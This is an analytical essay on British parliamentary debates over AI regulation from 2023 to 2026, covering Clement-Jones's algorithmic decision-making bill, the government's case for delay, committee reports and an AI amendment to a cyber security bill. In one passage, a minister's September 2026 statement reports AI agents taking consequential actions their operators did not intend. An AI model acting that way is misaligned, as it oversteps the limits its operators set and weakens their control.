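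Camrose, now in opposition, supported the aims but thought the drafting poor. He said "algorithmic" could describe almost any process, even one without a computer, and suggested using the white paper's definition, based on autonomy and adaptivity. He overlooked a schedule that limits the term to technology that assists or replaces human judgement. That definition is still very broad, and might include an ordinary spreadsheet. But his alternative could have excluded simple scoring tools that follow fixed rules and never learn, which can also do serious harm. Clement-Jones said only that he looked forward to debating the definitions.

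Camrose also objected to requiring a fresh assessment "for every update", since systems often change daily. The bill required one only when functionality or scope changed, though it did not say how large a change would count. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, pointed out that suppliers of large language models update them and withdraw old versions on their own schedule, and that a new version can answer the same question quite differently. An authority might therefore not know whether it was still using the system it had assessed.

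Camrose also complained that authorities would have to complete a detailed assessment before buying a system. This fits the February amendment better than the bill, which required only the transparency record before purchase and did not require the full assessment until before deployment. His objection about pilot projects was stronger. The bill exempted only systems in test environments, so a small trial on real cases would have needed the whole procedure, although such a trial would also have affected real people.

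Camrose found the bill too prescriptive and suggested that public bodies should instead have due regard to the white paper's five principles. Clement-Jones had tabled such a duty in February, when Camrose was the minister for AI, and the government had not put it into law.

Baroness Lane-Fox, who chaired an advisory panel on the government's digital centre, raised concerns about the cost. She understood that similar rules in Canada had been "very heavy and difficult" to put into practice. Clement-Jones replied that the Canadian government directive on which he had modelled the bill was "perfectly practical", but he offered no evidence on cost or staffing.

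Baroness Jones, his former ally on the data protection amendments and now a minister at DSIT, replied for the government. She said the transparency standard was already compulsory for departments under government policy, which was easier to revise than a statute, and that it covered risks and alternatives much as an impact assessment would. She added that data protection law dealt with most of the rest, and that the new Data (Use and Access) Bill, which replaced the one that had fallen, would also require human involvement in decisions to be meaningful. She therefore considered legislation unnecessary "at this time".

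Clement-Jones called this "a dangerous confidence" and predicted a loss of public trust, pointing to the 3.3 million people who had opted out of sharing their NHS data. He could have answered more directly that the test of meaningful involvement would catch officials who rubber-stamp a computer's decision, but would not help the housing benefit claimant if the officer gave her file real thought, even though the officer picked it out because of a biased score.

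The government's case on transparency was stronger than it had been a year earlier. Clement-Jones counted only nine published records at the time of the debate. Four days later the government added 14, according to Jones's letter to Camrose, *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* (2025), and it had added another 10 by early February. Clement-Jones also said the standard did not cover councils or police forces. But Lord Leong, replying for the government on 7 February 2025, said the compulsory scheme included local authorities, according to Hansard's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* (2025). Jones's letter, however, supports Clement-Jones, because it describes the standard as mandatory only for departments and their arm's-length bodies.

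The Lords passed the bill that day without amendment and sent it to the Commons. Westminster Brief's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* lists no activity after that date, and the bill lapsed when the 2024–26 session ended. Clement-Jones had meanwhile returned to data protection law to pursue part of his case. Hansard's *Report (1st Day) (Continued)* (2025) records that on 21 January 2025 he moved amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill to limit ministers' powers to change the law by regulation, and reminded the Lords that Baroness Jones had supported similar amendments in opposition.

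## The government's case for waiting, and the points in dispute

Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI until the July 2024 election, defended the white paper in the Lords. He and Clement-Jones disagreed mainly about when to legislate. According to Hansard, Camrose said in the debate on Lord Holmes's bill that every country would have to legislate once understanding of the most capable systems had matured. He also still expected to give regulators a duty to have due regard to the five principles.

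### Camrose's defence

Camrose's best argument was that existing regulators could "act now on AI within their own remits", whereas a new authority would first need an Act, staff and guidance.

He also thought an early law could do harm, because it might be ineffective, disproportionate or soon out of date. He applied this argument to two of Holmes's proposals. He said compulsory labelling of AI products was premature because no labelling technology had yet proved workable at scale, a specific objection that others could check. He was less convincing when he said it was too soon to require AI responsible officers. A company can name the person responsible for its software without first determining how dangerous the most advanced models are.

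In May 2024 he added that ministers wanted a deeper understanding of the risks in each sector before legislating. That understanding would be hard to gain under a voluntary scheme, because a company whose system goes wrong has no general duty to tell the government. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents would have restricted them very little and given ministers some of the evidence they were waiting for.

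Camrose said leading voices in civil society, academia and business had endorsed the approach, but he did not name them. The support he had in the Lords was conditional. In the debate of 24 July 2023, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, the crossbench peer Lord Ravensdale called the white paper "pretty sensible" and said a government cannot regulate what it does not adequately understand. But he also thought events had partly overtaken the paper, and he wanted its five principles put into law soon. Baroness Stowell, a Conservative who chaired the Lords committee on communications and digital policy, warned against letting "scaremongering" distract from present risks and opportunities. Her committee was about to examine which controls were needed now, so she wasn't asking ministers to wait either.

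### Was it too early?

On 24 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, Clement-Jones quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies. He asked whether the government would put "more risk and regulatory meat" in its AI sandwich. According to Parallel Parliament's record, Camrose replied that Britain spent more on AI safety than any other government. He said the government's experts had advised that regulation would be premature because nobody yet understood AI well enough. Premature rules might burden businesses needlessly and still miss unforeseen dangers.

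Russell's joke is poor evidence, since the number of rules an industry faces doesn't show whether it needs more. But the comparison makes a serious point, because a sandwich shop has to meet hygiene standards before anyone falls ill. Camrose's answer also has a weakness, because if the government's own experts did not understand the risks, that was a reason for caution about releasing powerful systems as well as about legislating.

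Three weeks later Clement-Jones asked whether Camrose was embarrassed that ministers seemed to give the regulation of pedicabs (pedal-powered taxis) in London a higher priority than AI. Camrose said he was "not embarrassed in the slightest". Parallel Parliament records that he cited the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI then at Meta, that regulating AI now would be like regulating commercial air travel in 1925. Camrose also said that "we lack the evidence".

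The history of aviation doesn't support his comparison. Britain had regulated civil flying since 1919, when it began to license pilots and require airworthiness certificates for passenger aircraft. The United States passed its first federal law on commercial aviation in 1926. Governments wrote these rules for the aircraft they had and revised them as aircraft changed. The comparison would better support waiting to regulate jet airliners, which nobody had yet built, and so AI systems far more advanced than those of 2023. It does little to justify waiting to regulate software that was already scoring benefit claims and sifting job applications.

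### Labour's promise

On 10 May 2024 Lord Leong, speaking for the Labour opposition, told the Lords that a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation" and set up a regulatory innovation office. Labour's manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. Labour won the election and launched the office that year, but did not introduce the regulation.

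In January 2026 Clement-Jones asked how ministers could claim to take superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) seriously when they had not even published a consultation after 18 months. According to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate*, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators already covered most AI systems and were acting. Her examples were data protection guidance and a sandbox for medical devices, neither of which addressed the most powerful models. She declined to speculate about future legislation.

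He went further in June 2026, in a short debate that Holmes had secured on whether Britain needed a cross-sector AI bill. He called the bill "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation", according to Westminster Brief. When another peer pressed for the reasons, the minister said that AI was a general-purpose technology and that regulators understood their own sectors. Camrose had said much the same two years earlier. That answer can't explain why Labour changed its mind, because both points were equally true when Labour made the promise.

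Clement-Jones was right that the promised law had not appeared, but he overstated what Labour had promised. He cited the manifesto as a mandate for "the cross-sector framework", whereas Labour had committed only to rules for a small group of developers. A government could have kept that promise without changing the white paper's approach to the recruitment firm, the bank and the council.

Not everyone who wanted regulation in June wanted a bill at once. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, said that doing nothing was "really dangerous" but asked for a commission like Mary Warnock's on human embryology in the 1980s, followed by a green paper and a white paper. This delay would have been more respectable than Camrose's because it had a procedure and an end, though it would still have taken years.

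### The incidents of 2026 and the cyber bill

The evidence changed over the summer. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, and Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, began attending Cabinet. Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a statement to Parliament on 7 September, reported several cases in which AI agents, left to work on a task for hours or days, had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had all reported such incidents. The institute had also found that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend.

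Narayan (2026), a minister, wrote to a Commons committee on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but at Labour's conference soon afterwards he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because the country lacked the data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to John Buyers, a technology lawyer, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, but the law does not forbid training powerful models as such. It also would not protect Britain from a model built abroad.

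By 12 October, Narayan was telling Parliament that the country "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. In his statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), he said ministers were considering how to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the Lords, to address the risk of losing control of AI. One option was to have organisations report near misses. The bill mainly sets security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water.

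A week later the government tabled an AI amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it was meant to help ministers establish how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and consultation and secondary legislation would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described a much larger measure that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. She objected that ministers had introduced it at the last stage for substantial amendments, with very little time for scrutiny.

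Her own account of how the clause works suggests a narrower power than her opening implies. A foreign developer could come within the bill if, say, an energy company or data centre used its model, because the developer might then count as a critical supplier. The power can reach developers abroad, but only through a link to a service the bill protects, and a shop that uses AI to choose its staff has no such link. Smith's complaint about scrutiny is harder to dismiss. Ironically, after three years of warning against hasty legislation, the government added its first significant AI powers to a cyber security bill at a late stage.

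In early December 2026 the bill was not yet law. The Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after the bill became law, the AI powers would need detailed regulations before companies knew what they had to do. A Lords committee had called the government complacent about national resilience and urged it to widen the bill's scope, according to Martin's *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026).

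The prime minister promised on 30 November to pass the bill. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned of "a dangerous tipping point" at which AI might improve itself without human direction. He proposed a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, but he did not announce an AI bill.

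Camrose had a reasonable case for waiting to regulate the most powerful models in 2023, when much of the danger was still conjecture. The government also used some of the time well, and the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models by June 2026. But waiting for evidence makes sense only if the government prepares to act on it, and when the evidence arrived, ministers had neither a draft bill nor a consultation to build on. The case for waiting was weak from the start for everyday decisions about benefits and jobs, because people could already describe the harm.

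### Do the existing regulators leave gaps?

The plans that regulators had published by May 2024 showed that they were paying attention to AI. But these plans can show little about fields that have no regulator, and publishing a plan gives a regulator no new powers.

In January 2026, almost three years after the white paper, Labour ministers wrote to 19 regulators, again asking for plans. The first request had covered risks and skills, but this time ministers asked how each regulator would enable "safe AI-powered innovation".

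During the June 2026 debate, a peer asked the minister what happens in a domain "with no competent regulator". She answered that consistency is not always the most important aim, and that each regulator is well placed to weigh its own statutory duties. This is a fair reply to someone who wants identical rules everywhere, but it doesn't address what happens where there is no regulator.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both Houses, gave Clement-Jones his clearest support. After ten sessions of oral evidence and more than 70 written submissions, it concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the law was "patchy and confused". Clement-Jones had called it "very patchy" in July 2023. The committee found that many regulators dealt with some of the harms but no single body co-ordinated their work, so some victims would get no redress. One of its examples, software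 that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, supports his complaint that the workplace had no effective regulator.

The committee also took a position on liability, where he had left the details open. It said developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and less chance of spotting a fault. It wanted responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. It called for an AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and risk-based rules for others. A human rights committee will naturally look for threats to rights, and it asserted rather than showed that none of this need hold back growth. But it had heard from technology companies, regulators and the minister before reaching its view.

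Two months later, the Commons committee that scrutinises the business department found that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026). Seven of the committee's eleven members were Labour MPs. Its report, *Guardrails for growth*, listed ten gaps, including too little legal protection for employees who raised the alarm. The government also had no legal power to examine a model before release, demand evidence of safety, require incident reports or stop a dangerous system from going into use. The committee also found that the AI Security Institute depended on companies' goodwill.

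In June, peers had drawn opposite conclusions from that goodwill. Lord Tarassenko noted that the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber capabilities. But he feared that a future government could shut the institute down overnight, and he wanted Parliament to make it an independent statutory body. A Conservative opponent of new rules took the same episode as proof that companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first, though it proves only that one company did so once. In October, Narayan said that ministers had spent weeks working with the laboratories and the US government to keep the institute's access to new models. A regulator with statutory powers would be in a stronger position, though it would still have to enforce those powers against companies based abroad.

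Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about this on 30 November and published the exchange as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham offered four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and AI that serves the public good. Byrne welcomed them as close to his committee's own. When he asked whether the companies would go along with them, Burnham said he had spoken to the leading laboratories, some of which wanted intervention, and that the principles should begin a conversation about "global guardrails". The four principles had the same weakness that Clement-Jones had objected to in 2023, which was that no company had to follow them.

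The two committees support different parts of his case. The human rights committee identified the same gaps he had described, in workplaces and public services, and cross-sectoral regulation would address them. *Guardrails for growth* concerns developers of frontier models, for whom he had proposed no particular rules, so it supports his general complaint about voluntary arrangements but not his remedy.

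Some fields also fit badly into a common set of rules. Baroness Antrobus, a Labour peer, told the June debate that AI in warfare "does not lend itself to cross-sector regulation". She described an American strike that hit a school in Iran. People had failed to update a database of targets, and the military's AI-assisted system worked through it too quickly for anyone to check. Preventing such a failure required military rules about verifying targets. Clement-Jones's model allows for specific rules on top of general ones, but the general ones would have added little here. Lord Thomas, a former senior judge, said that in legal services, confidentiality, bias and transparency raise the same problems as elsewhere. He wanted one set of principles "with sectoral adjustment where necessary", which is close to what Clement-Jones had proposed.

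### Does binding law hinder innovation?

Clement-Jones has long argued that clear rules encourage investment and public trust. His opponents answer that rules cost money and that new companies, unlike large ones, cannot afford compliance departments. The Conservative who cited Mythos made this case in June 2026, warning that "red tape" would put Britain at a competitive disadvantage. Both arguments are plausible, but neither side offered the Lords much evidence.

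Holmes pointed to telecoms, where he said regulation had enabled a successful British industry. Lord Black, who chairs the News Media Association, gave a more recent example. Google had just said it would give publishers more control over the use of their work, after the competition regulator imposed binding requirements on its search business. Lord Black concluded that big technology companies "will not flee" from proportionate regulation. But this was one company's response to one set of rules, in a market it had strong reasons to stay in, so it is not evidence of whether a start-up would choose London over San Francisco.

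The opponents' one useful piece of evidence was research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, cited by Smith, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. This suggests that European law may slow access to new models, which matters to companies that build on them. But Britain had no AI act, so other laws, such as those on data protection, or commercial priorities must account for a good part of the delay. The four-point difference between Britain and the EU need not come from the AI Act alone.

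Clement-Jones also told the Lords that the Ada Lovelace Institute had found that 89% of people supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. This is evidence that regulation would be popular, but to show that it helps innovation, he would also need evidence that people use AI more, or companies invest more, once such a regulator exists.

### Must British companies follow foreign rules anyway?

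His claim that exporters would have to meet foreign standards whatever Parliament did has proved more accurate for Europe than for America. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies to companies outside the EU that sell AI systems there. Its bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August. A British company subject to either set of rules gains little from the absence of a British law.

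The EU's timetable for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, is less helpful to Clement-Jones's argument. The duties covering these uses were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for most such uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. Companies that had prepared for the original date learned less than nine months beforehand that it might move. Clement-Jones had promised that binding rules would bring certainty, but here they did not. The proposed delay also gives some support to Camrose's warning about legislating before the practical details are clear.

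In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework is still voluntary, so exporters don't have to follow it. But a Texas law passed in 2025 gives some companies that follow the framework a defence against penalties, which lends some support to Lord Clement-Jones's argument that ignoring it carries a legal risk. An exporter would be prudent to adopt it, but the white paper also called for prudence from companies in the UK.
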